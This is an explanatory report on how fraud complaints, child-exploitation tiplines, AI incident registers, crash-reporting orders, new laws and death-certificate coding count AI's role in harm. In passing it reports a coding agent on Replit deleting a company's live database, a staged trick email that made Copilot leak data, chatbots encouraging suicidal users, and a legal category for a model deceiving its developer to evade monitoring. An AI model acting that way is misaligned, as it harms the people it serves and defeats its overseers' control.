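| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
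| Phishing or spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. This crime and phishing have the lowest shares, although a plausible business email is among the easiest things to write with a chatbot. Investment fraud has the highest share, perhaps because AI is often part of the sales pitch or because victims see a video of a celebrity and later learn that it was fake. People who are harassed with a fake picture of themselves know that they never posed for it. Criminals may use AI more for some crimes than for others, but they are unlikely to use it 14 times as often for investment fraud as for phishing, so the differences in the table probably depend more on when victims notice AI than on how often criminals use it.

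The FBI draws a similar conclusion from the losses. Victims lost more than $8 billion to investment fraud, including $632 million in cases with a reported link to AI. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realize how much AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraud involved no AI.

iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* took the gap as a sign that most victims can't recognize AI's role, and SecureWorld's *FBI* called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It would be a floor only if AI had been involved in every complaint that mentions it. Still, an undercount is much more likely than an overcount. If AI played a part in 30% of the investment complaints, that would be about 21,900 cases. Even if all 4,356 tagged complaints were correct, the tag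 would have caught only about 20% of them.

The missed cases remain in the FBI's figures under investment fraud, phishing or whatever other crime type the analyst chose. Tagged cases do too, because the tag is added to the crime type and doesn't replace it. The $632 million is therefore in both the investment total and the AI total, and adding the two totals counts it twice. An FBI brochure listing the ten costliest crime types correctly omits AI, which is not a crime type, although $893 million would have put it sixth, just behind romance scams. People who read only the brochure won't learn that the FBI counted AI at all.

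The figures can't show a trend yet. In its tables for victims aged 60 and over, the FBI marks AI with an asterisk for 2023 and 2024, explaining that it did not capture the descriptor in those years. A zero would have made AI-related fraud seem to begin in 2025.

### The CyberTipline's "Generative AI" box

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99% of them from online companies. Federal law requires American companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when they become aware of it.

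NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports did not involve AI-generated images.

The cause was a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". According to the technical instructions for companies, it means that a file contains content "believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and several companies with colleagues for an earlier study, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies used the box for a range of things. A company might tick it for a new image made by AI, a written request that asked a chatbot for one, an old photograph that a user tried to upload with a request, or an old photograph in the data used to train a model. The form has a text field for explanations, but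 companies can leave it empty.

#### How the figure was misread

In July 2025 the New York Times reported, under a headline about a flood of AI-generated images, that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. Amazon had submitted 380,000 of them, and OpenAI was second with 75,000. Other news outlets described a massive rise in AI-generated material, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence of such a rise. NCMEC was more careful in a later blog post but, according to Pfefferkorn, did not explain that the box could mean several things.

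Before training its models, Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web for known CSAM. Such scans compare hashes, short codes computed from a file that work like a fingerprint. Amazon removed the files that seemed to match and reported them to NCMEC. It told Bloomberg that none of the reported material was AI-generated, and Bloomberg published this explanation in January 2026. At least 78% of the 485,000 reports therefore did not concern AI-generated images, although the public had believed for six months that they did.

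Amazon clearly misused the box under the official definition, because the files were not AI-generated. A box for any connection to AI could reasonably include them, since Amazon found them while preparing to train AI models. The number would still have misled anyone who read it as a count of AI-generated images.

Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC on the day of the Bloomberg article, asking it to correct the public confusion and to redesign the form so that companies could state exactly what role AI had played. Pfefferkorn argued that, without extra information, a report of an old photograph in training data looked the same as a report of a new AI-generated image, and blamed this on the form as well as on Amazon.

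NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year effort to modernize its reporting systems and allow more detailed reports. It also said that the usefulness of any form depends on the information companies choose to give, and that Amazon's reports had not included even the file or its hash. An additional option such as "found in training data" would probably have prevented the misunderstanding. But Amazon could have written the same words in the text field, and no form can stop a company from submitting hundreds of thousands of automated reports without details.

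#### From 1.1 million reports to 4,376

Most of the files later turned out not to be CSAM either. Amazon had set its scan to flag even doubtful matches. It says it made 1,098,047 reports from training data in 2025. After people reviewed the files, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of the reports and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.6%) as false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026, although Amazon has a seat on NCMEC's board.

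The 99.6% is the share of Amazon's reports that were wrong, not the share of harmless files that the scan flagged, which is what "false-positive rate" means for tags. Amazon says it scanned billions of files. If it scanned two billion, it wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800, but confirmed CSAM was so rare that nearly every report was still a false alarm.

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with a "nexus" to generative AI in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's scans and contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Of the rest, more than 182,000 involved offenders who possessed AI-generated CSAM, generated it or tried to.

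The 182,000 figure is much better, but it still combines different things. A request that a chatbot refused may lead to a report even though no image exists. Roughly 200,000 of the 1.5 million reports are in neither group, and NCMEC's summary doesn't describe them. They may include the uploads and written requests that Pfefferkorn mentions. NCMEC's staff have also identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos since 2023, but this figure counts files over three years, so it can't be subtracted from the number of reports in a single year.

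It is also unclear how fast the problem has grown. The number of reports appears to have nearly tripled, from 67,000 in 2024 to 182,000, but the 2024 figure may contain the same error. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the box on those too, excluding them would leave a comparable 2024 figure of about 36,000. Nobody can calculate a growth rate until NCMEC restates the 2024 figure in the same way.

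Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume" and that there had never been a massive increase, which looks too strong given NCMEC's later figures. A count of 182,000 is still less than 1% of all CyberTipline reports, but it is nearly three times the whole AI-related count for 2024. The conclusion was natural at the time, because the director of the CyberTipline had told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon sent very small volumes of AI-related reports.

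Amazon's incentives help explain why it reported so much. A company that misses CSAM on its systems may face legal trouble and a scandal, while an unnecessary report does it almost no harm and leaves NCMEC with the work of processing it. Amazon said it had over-reported to avoid missing something. The bad publicity may have changed these incentives, since NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

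### Why the errors went in different directions

New York employers, fraud victims and Amazon differed in what they knew and in what they stood to lose by reporting it.

| | New York layoff notices | FBI complaints | CyberTipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | The employer | The victim, in free text | Mostly online companies |
| Do they know whether AI was involved? | Usually | Often not | Often |
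| Risk in mentioning AI | Bad publicity | Very little | Very little |
| Risk in leaving it out | None that is clear | None | Little, though failing to report CSAM can break the law |
| Likely error | Too low, by an unknown amount | Probably too low | Far too high |

New York employers know whether they bought software to do the work of the people they are laying off, but they have good reasons not to say so on a public notice. Most fraud victims would be willing to mention AI, but they don't know whether it was used on them. Amazon knew where its files had come from and reported enormous numbers of them, but readers misunderstood the box it used to do so.

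A fix that works for one system would therefore be useless for another. If New York defined its terms and punished false answers, employers might tick the box more often, but no definition can help a victim recognize a cloned voice. A broad definition doesn't guarantee a high count either. The FBI's wording, "contains a reference to" AI, is about as broad as a definition can be, yet its figure is still probably too low.

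A few companies that file many reports can also distort a total. Five companies submitted more than three-quarters of all CyberTipline reports in 2025, so one company's decision about a checkbox could multiply the national figure, whereas no single victim could do that to the FBI's count. Publishing the numbers by company helps but is not enough. The New York Times knew that 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon and still took them for AI-generated images, because it did not know what Amazon meant by checking the box.

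It also matters whether anyone can check the reports later. Amazon could correct its count because people could still review the files. The FBI tells victims on its complaint form to keep original evidence, so it could ask a random sample of them for voicemails and videos and examine those for signs of AI, although AI-written emails would be much harder to identify. New York's notices give a researcher almost nothing to check, because an empty checkbox can mean that technology played no part, that the employer preferred not to say, or that the person filling in the form skipped the question. The state could at least rule out skipped questions by requiring employers to choose yes or no.

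## Registers built only for AI incidents

An organization can keep a separate register that accepts only events involving AI, instead of adding an AI question to an old form. Readers then don't have to guess whether AI played a part. But the register still needs a reporting trigger and a set of categories, and these can leave out or misfile events, just as an injury survey does. The best-known AI registers rely on news stories. The US road-safety regulator keeps an AI register for car crashes, and new laws in Europe, California and New York require some companies to report serious incidents.

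### What the news brings in

One early entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) shows how a separate register can make a robot's role in an accident more visible. A robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. The entry, reproduced in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025), lists 24 workers as hospitalized, and the attached news reports mention 54 who needed treatment. In the national injury survey, a coder would probably have recorded exposure to a harmful substance, with the repellent as the source and the robot at most as a secondary source. The title of the AIID entry, by contrast, begins with "Warehouse robot". But a driverless cart that breaks one worker's ankle would probably never appear in the AIID, because few newspapers would cover it.

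The three main registers of this kind differ in how they collect events and what they accept:

| Register | How events get in | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | People submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors approve them | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated" |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | The OECD monitors news outlets and groups stories about the same event | Incidents that led to harm, and hazards that plausibly could |
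| AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) | Editors choose from public sources, including submissions | A sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm |

AIAAIC's definition excludes anything a company keeps secret. The OECD's monitor accepted no submissions from the public as of early 2025, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), so a victim whose case no journalist had covered could not add it by submitting it themselves.

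These choices greatly affect the totals. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,027 entries from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AIID. The OECD count is nearly six times the AIID count. Both registers cover all kinds of AI worldwide, so most of the difference must come from how they collect and define incidents. Adding the three counts would include some events more than once.

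Journalists prefer events that are surprising or controversial. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that only a very small fraction of incidents covered in the media reach the AIID, almost all through English-language reports. The number of reports attached to an incident doesn't measure public interest, because a single prolific submitter often supplies most of them. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the United States accounts for 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents and China for 5.9%. Tesla is the most frequent deployer in the AIID, with 39 incidents, or 6%. Its cars may be unusually dangerous, but they are also common and famous, and reporters know to ask whether the driver-assistance system was on.

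News coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI brings more reports into the AIID, but that each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. It considers the underreporting effect much stronger. If that is right, the AIID could record fewer robot injuries even as they become common.

### Categories and the people who apply them

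The AIID offers several classification schemes. One sorts incidents by the system's goal, the AI method and the technical cause of the failure. Another, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts them by harm and separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database. A search for one category will therefore miss incidents that fit it but haven't been coded.

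The warning that a list of methods from before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other" applies to schemes that classify incidents by technology. Categories of harm should last longer, because a broken bone is the same injury whatever software was involved. But those categories are also close to the ones in ordinary injury and crime statistics, so the main information a register gains by using them is that AI was involved.

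Coders also have to agree on where an incident belongs. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance. It is 1 if they agree perfectly, and 0.5 if they agree on 90% of incidents but would agree on 80% by chance. Popchanovska and colleagues measured it for the ways organizations responded to incidents. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) measured it for the work tasks involved, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) measured it for whether an incident fully matched a research question.

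| Study | What the coders judged | Kappa between people | Kappa between AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Full match with a question | 0.56 and 0.68 | 0.69 and 0.81 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Type of response | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Work tasks | 0.89 | 0.76, then 0.97 |

In two of the three studies, agreement between the AI and human coders was higher than agreement among the human coders. A language model could therefore probably code the whole AIID about as consistently as volunteers would. The 0.97 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested their instructions to the model on the same 100 incidents they had used to refine them. That study's list of tasks also had gaps, as other code lists do, and the researchers dropped about a quarter of the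 286 incidents because no task fitted them.

High agreement between coders doesn't mean that their codes are correct, because they all read the same news story. If the reporter wrongly blamed an algorithm, all the coders will too. Models can also introduce errors. When Popchanovska and colleagues had a second AI model compare 375 extracted statements with the original articles, about 13% were unfaithful. Most of these had dropped a hedge or the name of whoever made the claim, which can make an alleged harm look like an established one.

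### Separating harm from use and publicity

Even a perfectly coded register has the problem that its total depends on three things at once:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that use of a chatbot triples, each conversation becomes half as dangerous, and journalists notice twice as large a share of the harms. The register will then list three times as many incidents, even though the chatbot has become safer.

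Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. An analyst writes a precise question of the form "among these people or systems, exposed in this way, how many harms of this kind occur per year?", then estimates harm and exposure in two periods and compares their growth. If both exposure and harm per exposure are rising, the risk is "escalating". If exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, it is "mitigating". Two more categories cover falling exposure. When the evidence is too poor, the analyst should classify the risk as "unclassifiable". For example, analysts should give no estimate if experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

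This works best when the register's bias is stable. If it catches 1% of harms in both years, the missing 99% don't distort the comparison. But publicity about chatbots and suicide, the subject of the framework's case study, has not been stable. The case study covered conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

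Nearly all of that increase must come from three entries that each describe many conversations, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A single corporate disclosure can therefore outweigh every individual case in the database. Three other 2025 entries were safety tests in which testers prompted the harmful replies. The framework treats such counts as a hard lower limit on the true harm, which is valid only if each entry describes something that happened to a real person.

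A newer register, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), handles this distinction better. It covers AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a browser or a company's database. Each of its 487 records has a field for whether anyone was harmed. One incident counted as harm is that a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database. A trick email that made Microsoft's Copilot leak data counts only as a demonstration, because researchers staged it and no customer was harmed.

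Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved real harm. That share is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and accidental failures, but in only five of the 285 records of weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would fall without any change in safety. Among generative systems that acted themselves, the share rises from 24% to 31% if records from one prolific security blog are left out.

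The registry also records the AI's causal role, which hardly any official form does. The agent acted in 380 records, was the target in 69, and produced output that a person acted on in 36. The coders marked 113 of these judgments, nearly a quarter, as debatable, even though they had designed the field to record causal role. There is no kappa score for agreement between the reviewers, because the second could see the first one's labels.

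The registry excludes, by design, deepfakes and older classifiers that rank applicants or decide eligibility. It would therefore not cover a parent deceived by a cloned voice or someone like Derek Mobley, who sued over Workday's screening tools. It also relies on public sources, so it rarely has the evidence an investigator would need most. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and details of its tools, which companies seldom publish.

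### Crashes with automation switched on

Cars have a register that doesn't depend on news reports. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive, and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which do all the driving under at least some conditions.

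NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The 30-second window is included because a system may hand control back just before impact, and the crash would otherwise appear to involve only the driver. A company must report within five days if someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, the company must also report within five days if a vehicle was towed.

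The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, narrowed the rules for minor crashes. Companies now report these only for automated driving, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, their vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. This excludes many cases in which another driver bumped into a stationary robotaxi, so counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. NHTSA also stopped requiring a monthly report from companies with no crashes, so a missing report can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them.

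The order is still in force and runs for three years from April 2025. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for renewed approval to collect the reports and said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It named 106 reporting companies and expected about 3,700 crash reports a year on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving. Failure to report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. This gives companies a far stronger incentive to report than New York's layoff form does, but the robotaxi company Cruise still failed to fully report a crash in which its vehicle dragged a pedestrian.

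#### Police forms and the federal count

Police crash forms have a different trigger. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 in damage, and around half of all crashes never reach police records. The forms also vary by state. The fifth edition of the national guideline for them added a field for autonomous vehicles, as ITS Digest's *States Urged to Utilize Updated Traffic Crash Guideline* reports, but states decide whether to adopt it. The National Safety Council once found that no state recorded whether automation was engaged during a crash, according to Automotive Fleet. If the form doesn't record automation use, a crash involving driver assistance is recorded only as a rear-end collision or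 a car hitting a tree.

NHTSA's register and the police records count different things, so nobody can compare their totals directly. To make a fair comparison, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 on Level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver under set conditions. They removed duplicates, read the narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash.

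| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Records in the federal data | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Usable crashes on public roads with automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes a person might have reported to police | 159 |
| Of these, Waymo vehicles without a human driver | 64 |

Comparing the 1,692 records directly with police statistics would overstate the crashes more than tenfold. Some of the recorded crashes were trivial, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. This register exaggerated AI's part in accidents, which older forms usually understate.

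The 64 Waymo crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The result depends on the researchers' judgment of what people would report, but other methods have given similar results. The comparison was possible only because Waymo publishes its mileage, which it says had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Other companies don't have to publish theirs, so the same calculation can't be done for them.

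The federal count also includes crashes regardless of whether the automated vehicle helped cause them. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 23 of the 159 crashes. In many of the others, a human driver ran into the automated vehicle.

Researchers can conclude even less from the counts for driver assistance. Nobody outside the companies knows how many miles drivers cover with these systems on, so researchers can't turn the 3,700 reports a year into a rate. A company also has to learn of a crash before it can report it, so a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data will probably report more crashes than a manufacturer that waits for complaints. NHTSA says it did not design the register for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

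Outsiders can't always tell which system was on during a crash, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative and the system version confidential. Researchers would need both to separate Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, from the more ambitious Full Self-Driving (FSD). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in the federal records but had to work with redacted entries.

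The register leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything and the patient dies, the order requires no report. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to address a "clear pattern" of such interference. NHTSA learned of the problem anyway, and it also uses complaints and news stories, but nobody can count these delays from the crash data.

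### Incidents that companies must report by law

Two hypothetical harms illustrate the scope of the new laws. In one, the driverless cart breaks a warehouse worker's ankle. In the other, a hiring program scores older applicants slightly too low, and several hundred people lose interviews without knowing why.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reports are due within two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. The broken ankle would qualify only if the law classes the cart's detection model as high-risk and the injury counts as serious harm to health, and a lawyer could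 dispute both.

The Act covers the hiring program more clearly, because it treats recruitment as a high-risk use. Age discrimination could count as a breach of fundamental rights, so Article 73 can in principle cover a diffuse harm that no injury survey would record. But someone would have to compare the scores of many applicants to discover the incident. If nobody does, the company can comply with the law without reporting anything.

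Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. In July, the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, and not all of the Act's obligations were in force that month, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). The reporting requirement may therefore no longer apply from the original date. Even once companies start reporting, the public may see little, because Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

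California's SB 53 would not require a report in either case. It applies only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which involve death, bodily injury or the effects of a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't cover a small model in a warehouse cart. Even if the hiring program used a frontier model, lost interviews would be neither an injury nor a catastrophe. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition, so it would not require a report in either case. An earlier version of the act would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

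The fourth kind of incident in SB 53 is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Such an incident counts even if nobody is hurt. Injury, crime and employment statistics have no category for it, so reports under the law could reveal incidents that older systems would miss. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident to the state, but the law doesn't require the reports to be public.

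### Connecting a register to ordinary statistics

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. A safety engineer who reads about a robot puncturing a can of bear repellent can move aerosol cans out of robots' reach without knowing how often such punctures occur. Separate AI registers are useful for collecting these cases, and they can record failures that older lists have no code for, such as an AI agent deleting a database.

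Calculating a rate of harm requires a measure of use, and calculating AI's share of all harm requires a total counted by the same rules. Teoh and colleagues had both for Waymo's driverless cars. They compared 64 Waymo crashes with 900,509 cases of human drivers in police-reported crashes in the same areas, or about 14,000 for each Waymo crash. But they had to read hundreds of narratives to do this, and they call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. They recommend that NHTSA keep one main record per crash, use the same crash and injury codes as its other databases, and require companies to report mileage by month and location. NHTSA has declined to collect mileage in the register, saying this would change its focus and add to the burden on companies.

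Linking individual records might be easier. NHTSA's form includes the vehicle identification number, which police commonly record too. The agency could use that number and the date to match crashes across the two sets of records. It would then learn which police-reported crashes involved automation and which serious crashes the companies had failed to report.

The news-based registers are much harder to link. Comparing them with each other doesn't show how many incidents they all missed, because their sources overlap and a story in one register is more likely to appear in the others. Some entries correspond to an official record. For example, the bear repellent entry gives the employer and the place, which should be enough for an official with access to Amazon's logs to find the injuries there. The entry on the deleted Replit database has no official counterpart, because no agency counts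 such deletions.

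## How new codes changed the statistics of disease and drug deaths

Health statisticians have been adding categories to the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for more than a century, and the United States has used ten successive editions since 1900 to sort deaths by cause. Nearly every American death produces a certificate, so when a cause has no code of its own, the deaths it leads to still count toward the total, but under other causes. Death statistics are therefore good evidence of how absorption works and how much of it a new code can undo.

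### A cancer without a code

Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs, and its main known cause is asbestos. Health officials use deaths from it to find places where people once breathed in asbestos. Until 1999 they could hardly do this with American death statistics, because the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) classified cancers by where in the body they began, while mesothelioma is defined by its cell type.

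Coders classified mesothelioma by the site the doctor had written down. They coded "pleural mesothelioma" as cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and "mesothelioma of the lung" as lung cancer. They put "mesothelioma" alone in a residual category for cancers with no stated site.

In January 1985 a radiologist in northeastern Minnesota told the state health department that an unusual number of people there had thickened pleura, a possible effect of asbestos. For *The "Missing Cases" of Pleural Malignant Mesothelioma in Minnesota, 1979-81*, Lilienfeld and Gunderson (1986) searched the coded records for four parts of the state. They found one death from pleural mesothelioma but had expected nine. They then read 1,325 certificates for related cancers and found eight. Coders had put four of these under lung cancer, two under cancers with no stated site, one under cancers of the chest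 and one under the pleura. One of the certificates coded as lung cancer mentioned asbestos as a possible cause.

Lilienfeld and Gunderson estimated that the codes understated mesothelioma deaths by a factor of four to eight. Their estimate was based on only eight deaths, too few for a reliable figure, but a larger study, *Use of Death Certificates for Mesothelioma Surveillance* (Davis, Martin and Kligler, 1992), found an undercount at the upper end of that range. It used the Massachusetts cancer registry, in which hospitals record the cell type. Laboratories had confirmed 97% of the registry's mesothelioma cases under a microscope. Of the 299 patients who had died and had a certificate on file, the codes for cancers of the pleura and the abdominal lining identified 36 (12%), while reading the certificates identified 248 (83%).

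The 12% may be low for the country as a whole, since earlier researchers found 23% to 24%. The codes were also used for the wrong deaths: half of the 76 Massachusetts deaths assigned to them from 1983 to 1987 showed no sign of mesothelioma in the registry or on the death certificate.

The other 51 patients had mesothelioma, but their death certificates didn't mention it. A new code could not have identified these deaths, because coders work from the certificate and don't see the biopsy. A prompt on the form, like the pregnancy checkbox that states later added, might have reminded some doctors to record it. Davis and colleagues expected a specific code to identify about 80% of mesothelioma deaths, which would still be a large improvement.

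Percy (1986), in *Identifying Mesotheliomas on Death Certificates*, reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) planned to include a code for mesothelioma in the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), due in 1993. The United States began using ICD-10 for deaths in 1999, 13 years after the paper and nearly four decades after evidence linking mesothelioma to asbestos had begun to accumulate. Until then, Percy thought, it was "practically impossible" for most researchers to find these deaths, because they had only the published statistics and could not read the certificates.

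### Coding the same deaths twice

Deaths from cancer of the pleura fell from 410 in 1998 to 99 in 1999. The disease had not suddenly become rarer. Most of the deaths that coders used to put there now had a code of their own. This is a break in series, and statisticians measure such breaks by dual coding, which means classifying the same records under both the old and the new list. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, did it in four steps:

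1. They took the certificates of people who died in 1996, which coders had already classified under ICD-9.
2. They classified the same certificates again under ICD-10, mostly with software. The software rejected about a fifth of them, and staff had time to code only a few of those by hand. That left 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the year's total.
3. For each cause, they divided the new count by the old one to get the comparability ratio.
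4. They multiplied the ICD-9 figures for 1998 by this ratio, to make them comparable with the ICD-10 figures for 1999.

comparability ratio = deaths from a cause under the new list ÷ deaths from that cause under the old list

Influenza and pneumonia show why this matters. The published count was 91,871 deaths in 1998 and 63,686 in 1999, a fall of 30.7%. An official who knew nothing about the new edition might have credited a vaccination campaign. But the comparability ratio was 0.6982, so the 1998 deaths would have come to about 64,144 under ICD-10:

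91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144

On a comparable basis, deaths fell 0.7%, from 64,144 to 63,686. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from a change in the rule for choosing which illness to count as the cause of death. Doctors often list pneumonia together with the illness that led to it, such as a stroke. Under ICD-10, coders choose the other illness in many more of these cases.

Changes in wording and rules affected other causes too:

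| Cause of death | Comparability ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders more often choose the illness that led to pneumonia |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 0.8527 | The certificate had to make clear that the vehicle had a motor |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | Gains and losses nearly cancelled out |
| Septicemia (blood poisoning) | 1.1949 | Coders choose it over pneumonia, and it now includes septic shock |
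| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | It now includes "Alzheimer's-type dementia" |

The ratio for motor vehicle accidents is especially relevant to AI. Under ICD-9, coders could assume that a vehicle on a highway had a motor. ICD-10 didn't allow this assumption, so about 15% of these deaths moved to another category because doctors had left out a detail they thought was obvious. American statisticians then kept the old assumption for accidents on roads, which brought the ratio back up to 0.9754.

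A comparability ratio also goes out of date if doctors change what they write on death certificates. Between 1996 and 1998, terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" became more common on certificates. Anderson and colleagues calculated that the ratio for Alzheimer's disease would have been at least 1.69 if it were based on 1998 deaths, so using the published ratio of 1.55 would have made deaths from the disease seem to rise faster than they did.

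A completely new category may have no ratio because the old classification has no count to compare with the new one. This was the case for mesothelioma, which had no count under ICD-9. Records coded under both systems still show how its deaths had been classified. Of 2,386 deaths in 1996 that belonged under the new mesothelioma code, 57% had been coded under ICD-9 as cancers with no stated site, 19% as unspecified lung cancer, 13% as cancers of the pleura and 11% as something else. But mesothelioma made up only 4% of all deaths coded as cancers with no stated site and 0.3% of those coded as unspecified lung cancer. A researcher could use such shares to estimate totals for nearby years, but would have to reread the certificates to identify the individual mesothelioma deaths.

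### Finding fentanyl in the text

Overdose deaths get codes for the drugs involved as well as for the underlying cause. Heroin, methadone and cocaine each have their own code, but fentanyl, the opioid involved in most recent American overdose deaths, is coded under "other synthetic narcotics". That code also covers the painkiller tramadol and Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, according to *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths* (Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad, 2026).

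Federal statisticians and the FDA went back to the literal text, the words the doctor or coroner had written on the death certificate, instead of waiting for another edition of the ICD. *Using Literal Text From the Death Certificate to Enhance Mortality Statistics* (Trinidad, Warner and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that searches three parts of the certificate: the chain of causes, other contributing conditions, and how any injury occurred. The program uses more than 3,100 search terms, including brand names, street names and common misspellings, and links each to a standard name.

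A plain keyword search would wrongly count a drug as involved in a phrase like "methicillin resistant staphylococcus aureus infection", which names a drug but describes a bacterial infection. The program therefore also checks the surrounding words. Trinidad and colleagues give the example "Ingested illicit and Rx drugs (heroin and methadone); Hx of opioid abuse", where "Rx" means prescription and "Hx" means history. The program removes the punctuation and finds four drug mentions: "drugs", "heroin", "methadone" and "opioid". It attaches "illicit" and "Rx" to "drugs", then replaces each run of drug names with an asterisk, which leaves "ingested * Hx of * abuse". It compares the result with a list of about 1,600 phrases that the researchers had already classified. A drug counts as involved unless the phrase suggests otherwise. Because of the asterisks, the researchers did not have to list every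 combination of drugs.

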